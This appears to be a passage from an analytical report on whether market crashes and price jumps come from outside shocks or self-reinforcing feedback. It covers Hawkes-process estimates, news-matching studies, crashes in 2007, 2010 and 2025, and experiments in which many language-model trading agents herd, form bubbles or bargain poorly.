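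The strongest case against a critical market comes from Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*. They used the data to choose how flexible the background rate should be, keeping extra parameters only where they improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. With this method, they strongly rejected n = 1.

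Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, extended the work to the euro–dollar rate and the E-mini contract. Holding the background rate constant made little difference in windows of up to two hours, but over several days it raised the estimate of n by as much as 0.3, enough to make a true value of 0.7 look like 1. When the background rate could vary, the estimate depended little on window length and was usually far from 1. With a related model for counts of events, Wehrli and colleagues could reject n = 1 even over months.

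These results make it hard to defend the claim that markets are always close to critical. They also support using short windows, where assuming a constant background rate does little harm. Estimates of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for reactions within a day are therefore more credible than estimates near 1, although the 0.6 to 0.8 range includes order splitting.

But a flexible background rate also biases the estimate. The criterion can show that activity rose slowly during the afternoon, but not why. If traders were still reacting to the morning's losses, the fitted background rate would absorb their reactions, and the analyst would count them as exogenous. With a constant background rate, the analyst would instead count all slow variation as feedback. The estimate of n thus depends on how fast the analyst allows the background rate to change, and no record of event times can show which slow changes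 came from outside.

### Data that would separate the two cases

The most direct remedy is to record the suspected signal and compare only windows in which it had the same value. Across those windows, the variance of the count falls to about the mean if the signal drives the trading, but stays about 25 times the mean if events trigger each other. Bai's study of bitcoin trading similarly removed the part of each order that was predictable from prices on Binance.

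Account identifiers would show how many apparent reactions are one trader continuing a large order. Knowing what each trader could have seen before trading would also help, since nobody can react to a trade they have not yet seen.

An experiment could distinguish feedback from a shared signal even if the signal is unknown. Suppose an exchange blocks one order in ten at random, before any other trader sees it. If feedback drives the trading, each submitted order triggers only 0.72 others on average, so the 20 outside orders lead to a total of about 71 submitted orders instead of 100. If traders are responding to a shared signal, they still submit 100.

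| | Feedback | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean count per window | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the count | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Estimated n | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True n | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance divided by mean, when the signal is the same | 25 | 1 |
| Orders submitted when one in ten is blocked | 71 | 100 |

Order splitting would complicate the experiment, because a fund halfway through a large purchase would probably resubmit a blocked piece. The exchange would have to track each account and exclude repeated attempts before comparing the totals.

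## What price jumps and crashes reveal about triggers and amplifiers

Trade times do not show whether trades trigger one another. A single large price move may be more informative, because researchers can check whether news came just before it and compare how the market behaved before and after.

### Matching jumps to news

*Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) compared one-minute price moves with newswire stories. It counted a move as a jump if it was more than four times the average one-minute move of the previous two hours. In about 160 US stocks over 149 days, it found 177,674 jumps, or seven to eight per stock per day, but only 6,443 news items about the companies. Even if every item had caused a jump, news would explain less than 4% of the jumps.

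The actual link between news and jumps was much weaker. A jump was about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after a news item, so roughly half of the jumps in those minutes would probably have happened anyway.

News matters more for larger moves. At a threshold of eight times the average, each stock had one jump every day and a half and one news item every three days. Jumps with news become rare more slowly as size increases, with a tail exponent of 2.7 compared with 4 for jumps in general. Bouchaud extrapolated from these curves and estimated that jumps with news would outnumber those without only at about 60 times the normal move, far beyond anything in the data.

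Company news leaves out interest rates, oil prices and politics, so Joulin and colleagues counted jumps as caused by economic news whenever about a tenth of the stocks jumped in the same minute. Those minutes contained only 13% of all jumps, and adding jumps shared by a whole industry raised the figure to 21%.

Large trades did not explain the rest. Joulin and colleagues found that the more extreme the price moves and trading volumes were, the less often the two coincided. This counts against Gabaix and colleagues' theory that the largest investors' trades cause the largest moves. But a large order split over several hours would not stand out in any one minute's volume.

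### Build-up and decay

Jumps with and without news also differ in shape. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, studied 300 New York stocks from 2015 to 2019. They grouped neighbouring jumps into clusters and discarded any that overlapped with clusters in more than 30 other stocks, because economic news might have caused them. Of the 106,680 clusters they kept, 1,073 began within a few minutes of news about the company.

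They described average volatility on each side of the first jump with the curve

N/|t − t<sub>c</sub>|<sup>p</sup> + d

where t<sub>c</sub> is the time of the shock, d is background volatility and N is the strength of the disturbance. The exponent p measures how steeply volatility rises or falls.

| | Exponent before the jump | Exponent after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| No news found | 0.36 | 0.40 |
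| News found | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, but it hardly rose before jumps with news and faded faster after them. The decay exponent was 0.68 with news and 0.40 without, so after an hour about 6% of the first minute's extra volatility remains with news, compared with 19% without. Joulin and colleagues had found the same ordering, with steeper exponents of about 1 with news and 0.5 without.

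A Hawkes process can produce both shapes. If its branching ratio is close to 1 and its kernel fades as 1/τ<sup>1+θ</sup>, activity falls with exponent 1 − θ after an outside shock, and rises and falls with exponent 1 − 2θ around a self-generated peak. The decay after a self-generated peak is slower because traders are reacting to the build-up as well as to the peak. With θ = 0.3, the predicted exponents are 0.7 and 0.4, very close to the measured exponents.

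This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Later estimates by Wehrli and colleagues cast doubt on a branching ratio near 1, and Marcaccioli and colleagues use the formula only as a convenient description. The model also predicts symmetry around self-generated jumps, but the fitted strength N was 0.59 after jumps without news and 0.235 before them. Marcaccioli and colleagues concede that undetected news might explain the difference. If some of these jumps were sudden outside shocks, the average would be stronger after the jump than before.

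The shape of a single jump doesn't reliably show whether it came with news. Marcaccioli and colleagues used the fitted curves of 5,782 clusters to predict which ones had news. Given one cluster with news and one without, their method ranked the pair correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier of that quality might flag two thirds of the clusters with news and one third of those without. In this sample, it would flag about 2,030 clusters, of which only about 210 had recorded news. The other 1,820 could be classifier mistakes or clusters whose news was missing from the feed.

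### Jumps in many stocks at once

In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) classified jumps without using news. They used wavelets to compare the hour before each jump with the hour after it. Wavelets are short wave patterns that an analyst can stretch to measure changes over one minute, several minutes or an hour. This gave 42 numbers per jump, and they then looked for the combinations of these numbers that varied most from jump to jump.

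The leading combination measured whether volatility was higher before or after the jump, so the difference in shape does not depend on the news labels. The method also separated jumps that quickly reversed from jumps that followed or opposed an existing price trend.

Aubrun and colleagues analysed 37,452 jumps in about 300 US stocks from 2015 to 2022. Only 4.3% came within three minutes of recorded news, but about half began suddenly, as jumps caused by outside shocks do. This gap arises partly because they kept jumps shared by a whole industry, which Marcaccioli and colleagues had removed. They suggest that some of these shared jumps began when one stock jumped and traders in similar stocks reacted.

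If so, a sudden onset shows only that the cause lay outside the stock's own recent trading, though it could still be inside the market. A gradual build-up is ambiguous too, because traders may be preparing for a scheduled announcement or acting on a leak.

Aubrun and colleagues argue that contagion causes many of the largest shared jumps. In most of these, nearly every stock jumps suddenly, but at least one shows a build-up beforehand. They propose that this stock moved first for internal reasons and that traders in the other stocks treated its jump as news.

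Measurement error could produce the same pattern. If an outside shock hits 50 stocks and each has a 5% chance of falsely showing a build-up, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With three stocks, it is 14%. The largest shared jumps would therefore seem to contain an internal trigger even if none did. One-minute data also cannot show which stock moved first.

Aubrun and colleagues give two further arguments for contagion. The number of stocks in a shared jump roughly follows the power law that a critical branching process predicts, and many stocks that jump together behave differently from one another before and after the jump. But news stories also vary widely in how many companies they affect, and companies can respond differently to the same story.

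### When no news turns up

Researchers have often treated price jumps without news as self-generated. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) calls it an "inevitable conclusion" that most jumps are "self-inflicted", because so few match a news item.

But the largest shared jump in Aubrun and colleagues' data had an obvious outside cause that their news feed missed. At 2:13 pm on 24 September 2019, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. An algorithm that found no company news would have labelled all 248 jumps endogenous.

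An outside order, such as a pension fund's sale to pay its members, may never be reported in the news. Failing to find news is therefore even weaker evidence against outside orders than against outside information.

*The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies that reached nearly the opposite conclusion about news, finding that jumps tend to follow soon after information arrives. The disagreement may come partly from how jumps are defined. In *Fact or friction*, Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij examined individual orders recorded to the millisecond and found that true jumps are rare. Many of the jumps detected in data recorded less often are brief bursts of volatility in which the price moves through many small steps. A method that finds seven jumps per stock per day probably includes many such bursts, and news may well explain more of the rare, true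 jumps.

The matching studies show that recorded company news explains few abrupt one-minute price moves and that many of these moves follow a build-up. They don't establish what share of jumps traders generate themselves. In Aubrun and colleagues' data, the share with an outside cause could appear to be 4% or 50%, depending on whether an analyst classifies jumps by matching them to the news feed or by their shape.

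For a whole crash, it is more useful to separate the trigger, which is the event that starts the move, from the amplifier, which is the mechanism that makes the move larger than the trigger alone would. Three well-studied crashes had quite different triggers, but forced or automatic trading played a part in all three.

### August 2007: one fund's sale and its neighbours' losses

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that choose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. These funds buy shares they expect to do well and bet against shares they expect to do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on them.

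Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large portfolios of this kind had been closed quickly. The most likely cause was a forced sale by a fund or trading desk that ran several strategies, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. When such a fund closes, it sells the shares that similar funds own and buys back the shares they are betting against. Those funds then lose money on both sets of positions, even if the market as a whole barely moves.

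The other funds have not yet reacted to anything. They lose money together because their strategies are similar. Amplification starts when they cut their positions to limit the losses, which moves the same prices further.

In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys from impatient sellers and sells to impatient buyers. It lost money that week but was profitable before and after. They concluded that many funds were selling assets to reduce their borrowing, and that market makers suddenly began withdrawing money on 8 August. They identified two bursts of selling from simulated portfolios, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

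The simulations fit this account well, but they don't identify the first seller. They also suggest that the selling began in July, so the sale on 6 August may itself have been a response to earlier losses. Without knowing how much the first fund sold, nobody can calculate how far prices would have moved if the other funds had kept their positions.

### 6 May 2010: a large sale in a nervous market

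Much better records exist for the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when E-mini S&P 500 futures fell by about 5% in minutes and then recovered. The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC (2010), the US regulators of futures and securities. It identifies the trigger as a mutual fund company's program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, starting at 2:32 pm.

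The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule created its own feedback loop, because the program sold faster when other traders passed contracts among themselves more often. A contract that changed hands five times within a minute added five to the volume and 0.45 contracts to the program's next batch of sales.

High-frequency traders bought about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

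*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of every account that traded the contract. The combined holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. High-frequency traders helped amplify the fall while responding to prices much as they had on the three previous days, so monitoring them for unusual behaviour would probably not have given a warning. The study supports the official account but is not independent evidence, because the regulators drew on an early version of it.

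CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on one seller. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. This matches the regulators' figures, which show that the fund sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the low.

The fund could have triggered the crash despite its small share of sales, since most of the selling in an amplified fall comes from other traders. But this does not show that it did. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found abnormal order flow hours before the crash. They also cite the data company Nanex, which argued that the fund never sent orders for immediate sale. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale.

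The recovery after the pause is better evidence about the amplifier. Prices rose while the fund sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000 of them, so its selling alone was evidently not enough to keep prices falling once other traders had returned. The low price may also have attracted buyers, so the pause may not explain the whole recovery.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far the sale would normally have moved the market. Their formula for price impact comes from about 400,000 orders that large investors placed while moving money between portfolios. It predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the market fell 5.12%, about eight times as much. They suggest that the unusual speed of the sale made its temporary effect larger.

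The eightfold difference is only a rough measure of amplification. For the main crashes of 1929 and 1987, the same formula was wrong by about a factor of two, in opposite directions. An error of that size would put the multiple for 2010 between about 4 and 17. The predicted 0.61% also includes other traders' ordinary reactions to a large sale. Any European news that separately pushed prices down would make amplification look stronger than it was.

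### 10 October 2025: a tariff announcement and forced sales

In October 2025 the trigger was clearly outside the market. An unscheduled announcement of 100% tariffs on Chinese imports started the largest wave of forced sales on record in crypto perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and never expire. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that within hours exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts.

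The amplifier was a loop of forced selling, as among funds that borrow, but here the exchange itself closes the positions. If a trader puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position, a 10% fall wipes out that money, so the exchange tries to sell before the price falls that far.

One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced sale, which makes it possible to measure this loop directly. In a second paper, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), Garcia Seuma calculates the branching ratio in dollars instead of numbers of events:

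λ = k × ρ

Here k is the relative fall in price per dollar of forced sales, and ρ is the value of further forced sales per unit of relative fall. In the first half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered prices by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $19.5 million of further sales. The ratio of further to initial forced sales was therefore about 0.2, which implies that feedback made forced selling only about 1.24 times as large as it would have been without it.

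A simpler calculation gave an even lower figure of 1.14, by dividing total forced sales through the order book ($733 million) by those in the first half-hour ($644 million). But this treats all the sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. Computers can close positions within seconds, so many of those sales could have been reactions to earlier ones.

The estimate of 0.2 is also fragile because price impact changed quickly. Price impact was six times higher in the following 50 minutes, and using that value for the first half-hour would put the ratio above 1. Garcia Seuma cautions that multiplying averages over long windows does not give the ratio at any particular moment.

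The exchange's rules also kept the ratio down. A backstop absorbed 63% of the forced sales without sending them to the order book, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. If all the forced sales had reached the order book with the same impact per dollar, the ratio would have been roughly 0.5 and the multiplier about 2.

The most important limit is that Hyperliquid is only one exchange. Its forced sales can lower prices on other exchanges, cause forced sales there and push its own prices down again. Suppose there are five equal exchanges, and each dollar of forced sales on one causes 15 cents of further sales on every exchange, including its own. The ratio is 0.15 and the multiplier about 1.2 when measured on a single exchange, but the ratio is 0.75 and the multiplier 4 for all five together. An analyst with records from one exchange could conclude that feedback was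 weak when it was strong across the whole market.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that bitcoin and two other large coins fell roughly 10 to 20% that day, while several less-traded coins lost more than half their value. The tariff announcement alone could not determine the size of each fall, although smaller coins may also be more sensitive to bad news.

### How large would the crash have been?

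Asking whether an order would have arrived anyway can work for one order, but a crash contains thousands, and the answer differs between them. Even the fund's sale in 2010 was partly a response to the market itself. CME Group described it as a hedge against world events and that day's worsening market, and once the selling program was running, its speed depended on other traders.

An analyst also cannot divide the fall into separate inside and outside parts, because the contributions overlap, as volatility and noise do in Gontis's model. If the fund's sale was the only trigger, the entire 5.12% fall depended on it, and by Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, 4.51 percentage points of that also depended on the amplifier.

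Asking how large the fall would have been without a particular amplifier avoids this problem, though the available data may not provide the answer.

| Event | Likely trigger | Main amplifiers | Estimated size without amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Forced sale by a large fund | Similar funds cut positions, and market makers withdrew | Unknown, because the size of the first sale is not public |
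| May 2010 | Sale of 75,000 futures contracts | Selling tied to volume, and too few buyers | A fall of about 0.6% instead of 5.12% |
| October 2025 | Tariff announcement | Forced sales that lowered prices and caused more forced sales | On Hyperliquid, perhaps 10 to 20% less forced selling; unknown for all exchanges |

The analyst also has to specify what the imagined market leaves out. If the 2010 program had sold a fixed number of contracts per minute, that would have removed the link between its sales and trading volume, but buyers would still have been scarce. Buyers would have been less scarce if market makers had been able to hold 60,000 contracts instead of 6,000, but the program would still have sold faster as volume rose. The two changes would probably have reduced the crash by different amounts, and the 0.61% estimate does not show how much either would have reduced it alone.

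## What happens when many AI agents trade in one market

The trading programs in those crashes followed rules that people had written or statistical models that people had fitted to market data. A language-model agent instead sends a description of the market and its owner's wishes to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and carries out the trade the model chooses. Thousands of owners can use the same model. If their agents all buy at once, the agents may be reacting to each other's trades, or the model may be giving them all the same answer.

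### How much money the agents trade

Older kinds of algorithm already dominate share trading. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70% of trading volume in the US and other major markets. The estimate probably includes many programs that learn little or nothing, since high-frequency trading already had a similar share of the US market in 2009.

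Language-model agents are newer and trade far less. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). That figure counts every use of a tool, including requests for market data, although *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes it as agents "transacting" 30 million times a day. Most uses are probably requests for information, since they average about 200 per account per day.

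In October these accounts held just over $250 million, only about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of the company's earnings call.

The number of agents could grow quickly. Robinhood has built agents into its app, where customers choose from a short list of OpenAI and Anthropic models. One of the OpenAI models is free until the end of the year, so many customers may use the same model. By default, customers must approve each trade. Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, and The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) adds the German broker Scalable Capital. Professional traders expect slower change in their own work, judging by St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

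A rough calculation shows that these agents can so far do little to the stock market as a whole. Suppose share prices fall by 1%, and every agent at Robinhood responds by selling a tenth of its account, or $25 million in total. If each dollar of selling lowers the market's value by $5, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for purchases, the extra fall is $125 million. The original 1% fall, in a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, erased hundreds of billions. The gain of this loop is therefore less than 0.001, and it would have to be 0.8 to make a fall five times larger. The calculation leaves out other brokers and any agents that funds run privately. Selling $25 million of one small company's shares could also have a large effect on their price.

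Most research can't show what would happen if AI agents' share of trading grew. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found 80 studies that tested complete trading systems by replaying past prices, by simulation or in live markets. Only 47 of them stated trading costs, and an agent that ignores fees will probably trade too often. When a study replays past prices, an agent's orders can't change those prices, so there can be no feedback. To observe feedback, researchers need agents whose trades move the prices that other agents see.

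### 3,505 agents on one model

DX Terminal Pro was such a market, and its agents traded real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 21 days of trading. Barton and colleagues belong to DX Research Group, which designed and ran the market, so the paper is not an outside assessment.

Each of 3,505 people put ether, a cryptocurrency, into a vault, an account that an agent managed. The agents traded twelve memecoins, tokens that typically have a joke theme and no earnings, and paid 2.3% in fees on every trade. Owners could adjust five settings, such as trade size and appetite for risk, and describe a strategy in their own words. They could also withdraw unused money or close their positions in an emergency, but they could not choose individual trades.

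All the agents used the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the same instruction template. About 12 to 15 times an hour, the software gave each agent fresh market data, its current holdings and its owner's wishes, and the agent decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The agents made 7.5 million decisions, about 300,000 of which led to an action on the blockchain. They traded about $20 million in total.

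On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not message each other, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase added to the volume and price momentum that the next agents saw.

Chance cannot explain a rush of that size. If the agents had acted at their average rate for the event and spread their trades evenly over twelve tokens, only about 80 of them would have bought FEET in a given hour. They may have been busier than average on the third day, but they would have had to be almost twenty times busier to produce the rush by chance.

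The largest rush to sell was in a token called POOPCOIN, with 438 sales and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. That gap is long for agents all responding to a single event, because every agent checked the market at least once every five minutes. If 438 agents had all decided to sell at their next check, they would have finished within about five minutes, with sales less than a second apart on average. But half of the gaps were 9.5 seconds or longer, so the selling must have lasted at least about 35 minutes, assuming that each sale came from a different agent. Later sellers therefore had time to see the effect of earlier sales. That fits feedback, although agents with different settings could also have responded to the same event after different delays.

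Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, where at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes, but they don't compare this count with what chance would produce. Suppose half of the 300,000 actions were sales, and the agents sold independently. If the sales were spread evenly over twelve tokens, each token would have about four sales every ten minutes, and fewer than 400 ten-minute windows would contain ten or more. If they were concentrated in six popular tokens, each would have about eight sales every ten minutes, and more than 5,000 windows would contain ten or more. Thousands of "cascades" could therefore occur because a few tokens are popular, even if no sale triggered another.

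The evidence that the agents behaved differently from each other has a similar weakness. Agents made 92.9% of their trades in five-minute windows that included both purchases and sales of the same token. But a window with 50 sales and one purchase meets that test, so a cascade can take place inside one. On the same rough assumptions, agents that chose between buying and selling by coin toss would make between 87% and 98% of their trades in such windows.

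Still, the figure shows that agents running on the same model don't necessarily all trade in the same direction. The owners' settings also affected how often agents traded. Agents on the highest activity setting traded on 16.8% of their turns, compared with 2.8% on the lowest.

### Feedback or a shared prompt?

Barton and colleagues say that the pattern of the cascades fits ordinary speculation, in which traders rush to buy whatever is attracting attention, and that the shared model, instructions and market data probably amplified it. They do not attribute the cascades to any one cause.

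Only agents could trade, so the price movements they saw came mostly from each other's trades. An agent that bought because the price was rising was therefore reacting to other agents. But the owners' instructions could still bring in outside causes. If hundreds of owners had read the same post about FEET and told their agents to buy it, the rush would have had a common cause outside the market.

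Tests before the launch show how much the shared instructions mattered. In one version, the instructions stated in their eighth paragraph that every trade cost 2.3% in fees, and only 3% of the agents' written reasoning mentioned fees. When the developers moved that sentence to the first paragraph, without changing the model, the wording or the market, the share rose to 74%. The edit changed the reasoning of agents across the whole test without any agent reacting to another.

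In another test, the instructions led agents to sell when they might have done better to hold. The market periodically eliminated its smallest token and compensated the holders. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours because the instructions emphasized the falling price rather than the compensation. After the developers rewrote the instructions to explain the compensation first, the share of money that agents kept invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. The elimination rule triggered the selling, and the shared instructions misled all the agents in the same way. Earlier sales may also have encouraged later ones by lowering the price, but the test did not isolate that effect.

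The developers kept the full text that each agent received before every decision, which would allow a better test of the FEET rush. They could give the model the same text again, with the other agents' recent purchases removed from the market data, and count how many agents still bought. Those agents would have been acting on their own instructions or on the model's habits, while the rest would have been reacting to other agents.

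### Price swings without any outside shock

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, removed outside causes altogether. They repeated a 2008 experiment with human subjects, replacing the people with language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so the asset's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The price in each period depends only on what the agents expect the next price to be:

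price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. Raising the average forecast by 1 raises the price by about 0.95, so the experiment's feedback loop has a gain just below 1. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 70 in one period. If the agents expect it to stay at 70, the new price is 69.5, and it will slowly return to 60. But the agents have to forecast two periods ahead of the last price they know. If they expect the price to keep rising by 10 per period, they forecast 90, and it jumps to 88.6. The jump seems to confirm the trend, so their next forecasts are even higher.

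Agents know the dividend, the interest rate and all past prices, but not the formula or each other's forecasts. They earn more when their forecasts are closer to the actual price. Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300, five times fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

The study tested 15 models, first in markets of six identical agents. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) formed a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. The other ten never did. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had formed bubbles.

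A model seems to need moderate ability to form a bubble. It must be able to extrapolate a trend, but a more capable model may calculate that the asset is worth 60 and keep forecasting that price. When Saxena and colleagues switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

These bubbles require both agents that forecast alike and feedback from their forecasts to the price. Six copies of one model extrapolate in much the same way, so their forecasts rise together. The trend they extrapolate exists only because their forecasts move the price.

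Mixed markets were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and ran the same market 50 times with different random seeds. About half of the runs had bubbles. In 12% of runs, the first half was fairly calm and a bubble formed in the second. A monitor who watched such a market for 25 quiet periods could easily have concluded that it was stable.

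Bubbles could form because the cautious models changed their behaviour. If the two models that normally forecast 60 had kept doing so, the price could never have exceeded about 11 times fundamental value, but in some runs it rose much higher. A second experiment examined this by placing a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models had stayed at or near 60 when trading only with copies of themselves. Among the Qwen agents, they began at 60 but switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned little.

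The switch's effect on the market depended on the new model. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast, and it earned an average of 535.5 per period, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. With Gemini in the market, bubbles took about 6.1 periods to peak, slightly less than the 6.6 with six Qwen agents. With GPT-5 Mini they took 9.2, because it blended the trend with fundamental value for longer. Testing each model on its own would have classed both as stabilizing and missed that Gemini made bubbles sharper in a market with other agents.

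The experiment shows that language models can produce large swings without news, but its design includes the feedback loop, so the results don't measure how strong such loops are in real markets. Some models also recognized the experiment. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and knowing the formula may have helped it earn more.

In two earlier studies, older models formed fewer bubbles than people do, and in a third, newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these markets were calmer because the agents varied too little. But four models in their own study formed bubbles every time with no variety at all, so the choice of model matters at least as much as variety.

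### Agents that learn from losses

Language models are already trained when they start trading, but many older trading algorithms learn by trial and error, which can lead to a different kind of instability. Anand and colleagues compared the two in a game about withdrawing money from a mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to redeem (sell its shares back to the fund) or stay. Staying pays well if the fund's investments are sound, but pays less the more other investors redeem.

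The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after every payoff:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far each new payoff shifts the estimate. In a made-up case, redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.8 on average. But if α is 0.5, a single default cuts the estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9, and the algorithm switches to redeeming. It then gets no new payoffs from staying, so the estimate remains at 0.9 unless the algorithm occasionally tries staying at random. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

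When there was a risk of default, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full withdrawal. The language-model investors never redeemed from a fund that strong, because they calculated the average payoff instead of learning from individual losses.

The language-model investors had trouble when the fund was in between, where staying is best if everyone else stays and redeeming is best if everyone else redeems. The investors were identical and received the same instructions, yet some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave, so only part of the group redeemed. This split, like the two-sided trading in DX Terminal Pro, shows that agents with a shared model do not always act alike.

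In *Ex Machina*, the full paper behind the comparison, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave each investor a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's condition. The language models then formed similar expectations of each other and redeemed when their readings fell below roughly the level that theory predicts. Q-learning investors still redeemed too often. The extra information made the language models more predictable, but also more likely to redeem at the same time when a fund weakened.

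Learning also makes it harder to tell whether a mass withdrawal comes from feedback. During training, there is feedback between agents because each redemption lowers what the remaining investors earn, which teaches them to redeem as well. Once trained, they can all redeem at the same moment without watching each other. A monitor who recorded only the day of the withdrawal would find agents with similar decision rules and no sign of one reacting to another. With a record of the training period, the monitor would also see how the agents had learned to redeem from the effects of each other's redemptions.

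### Why the experiments disagree

In some markets of language models, the agents trade too little rather than producing rushes or bubbles. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each have a private limit, which is the highest price a buyer can pay or the lowest a seller can accept. Each can trade one unit per round. In theory, six trades should take place each round at $2.00, but the traders aren't told this.

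Human traders get close to this price within a few rounds, but the language models did worse. The table shows how widely prices were scattered around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, averaged over ten runs for each model.

| Traders | Scatter in round 1 | Scatter in round 5 | Trades in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 |
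| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 |

The agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for someone else to give way. GPT-5.4 agents gave way the least, and many rounds ended before they could agree on a trade. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, so more time might have helped.

Neither news nor a self-reinforcing loop caused these scattered prices, and the agents did not need an agreement to bid cent by cent. Struski and colleagues warn that other researchers have read similar behaviour as a sign of collusion, when it may just be how the models bargain.

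Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between these findings. The comparison below omits details that vary by model.

| Market | How an agent makes money | What it sees of the others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX Terminal Pro | Selling a token for more than it paid | Prices and trading volume | Rushes to buy and sell |
| Forecasting game | Predicting a price that depends on all forecasts | Past prices | Bubbles with some models and some mixtures |
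| Fund withdrawals | Leaving a weak fund or staying in a sound one | No direct view of current choices | Q-learning agents run, and language models split |
| Double auction | Trading at a better price than its private limit | Every offer | Scattered prices and too few trades |

In the forecasting game, an agent earns money by predicting what the group will do, so following a trend is often sensible. A memecoin owner is in much the same position, because the token pays no dividend and is worth only what the next buyer will pay. But in the double auction, each agent has a private limit that sets what a unit is worth to it, and it cannot resell the units it buys. A rising price gives a buyer no reason to buy more, so a bubble cannot start.

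Herding depends on whether one agent's trade makes the same trade look more attractive to others. Seeing what others do is not enough to cause it. Agents in the double auction saw the most and reacted to each other, but had no rushes. In the GPT-5.4 markets, once one side had made the first offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at their own limit, giving up any profit, even though they would have lost nothing by asking for more at first. In DX Terminal Pro, agents saw only totals and prices, but these were enough to attract further buyers.

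How agents learn affects how quickly their behaviour can change. The Q-learning investors' behaviour changed over many rounds of payoffs and then stayed the same. Gemini-3-Flash changed strategy within a single market, without further training, because its instructions included its earnings and the latest prices. A model that passes a safety test before trading may therefore behave differently after it has seen other agents' prices for a few periods.

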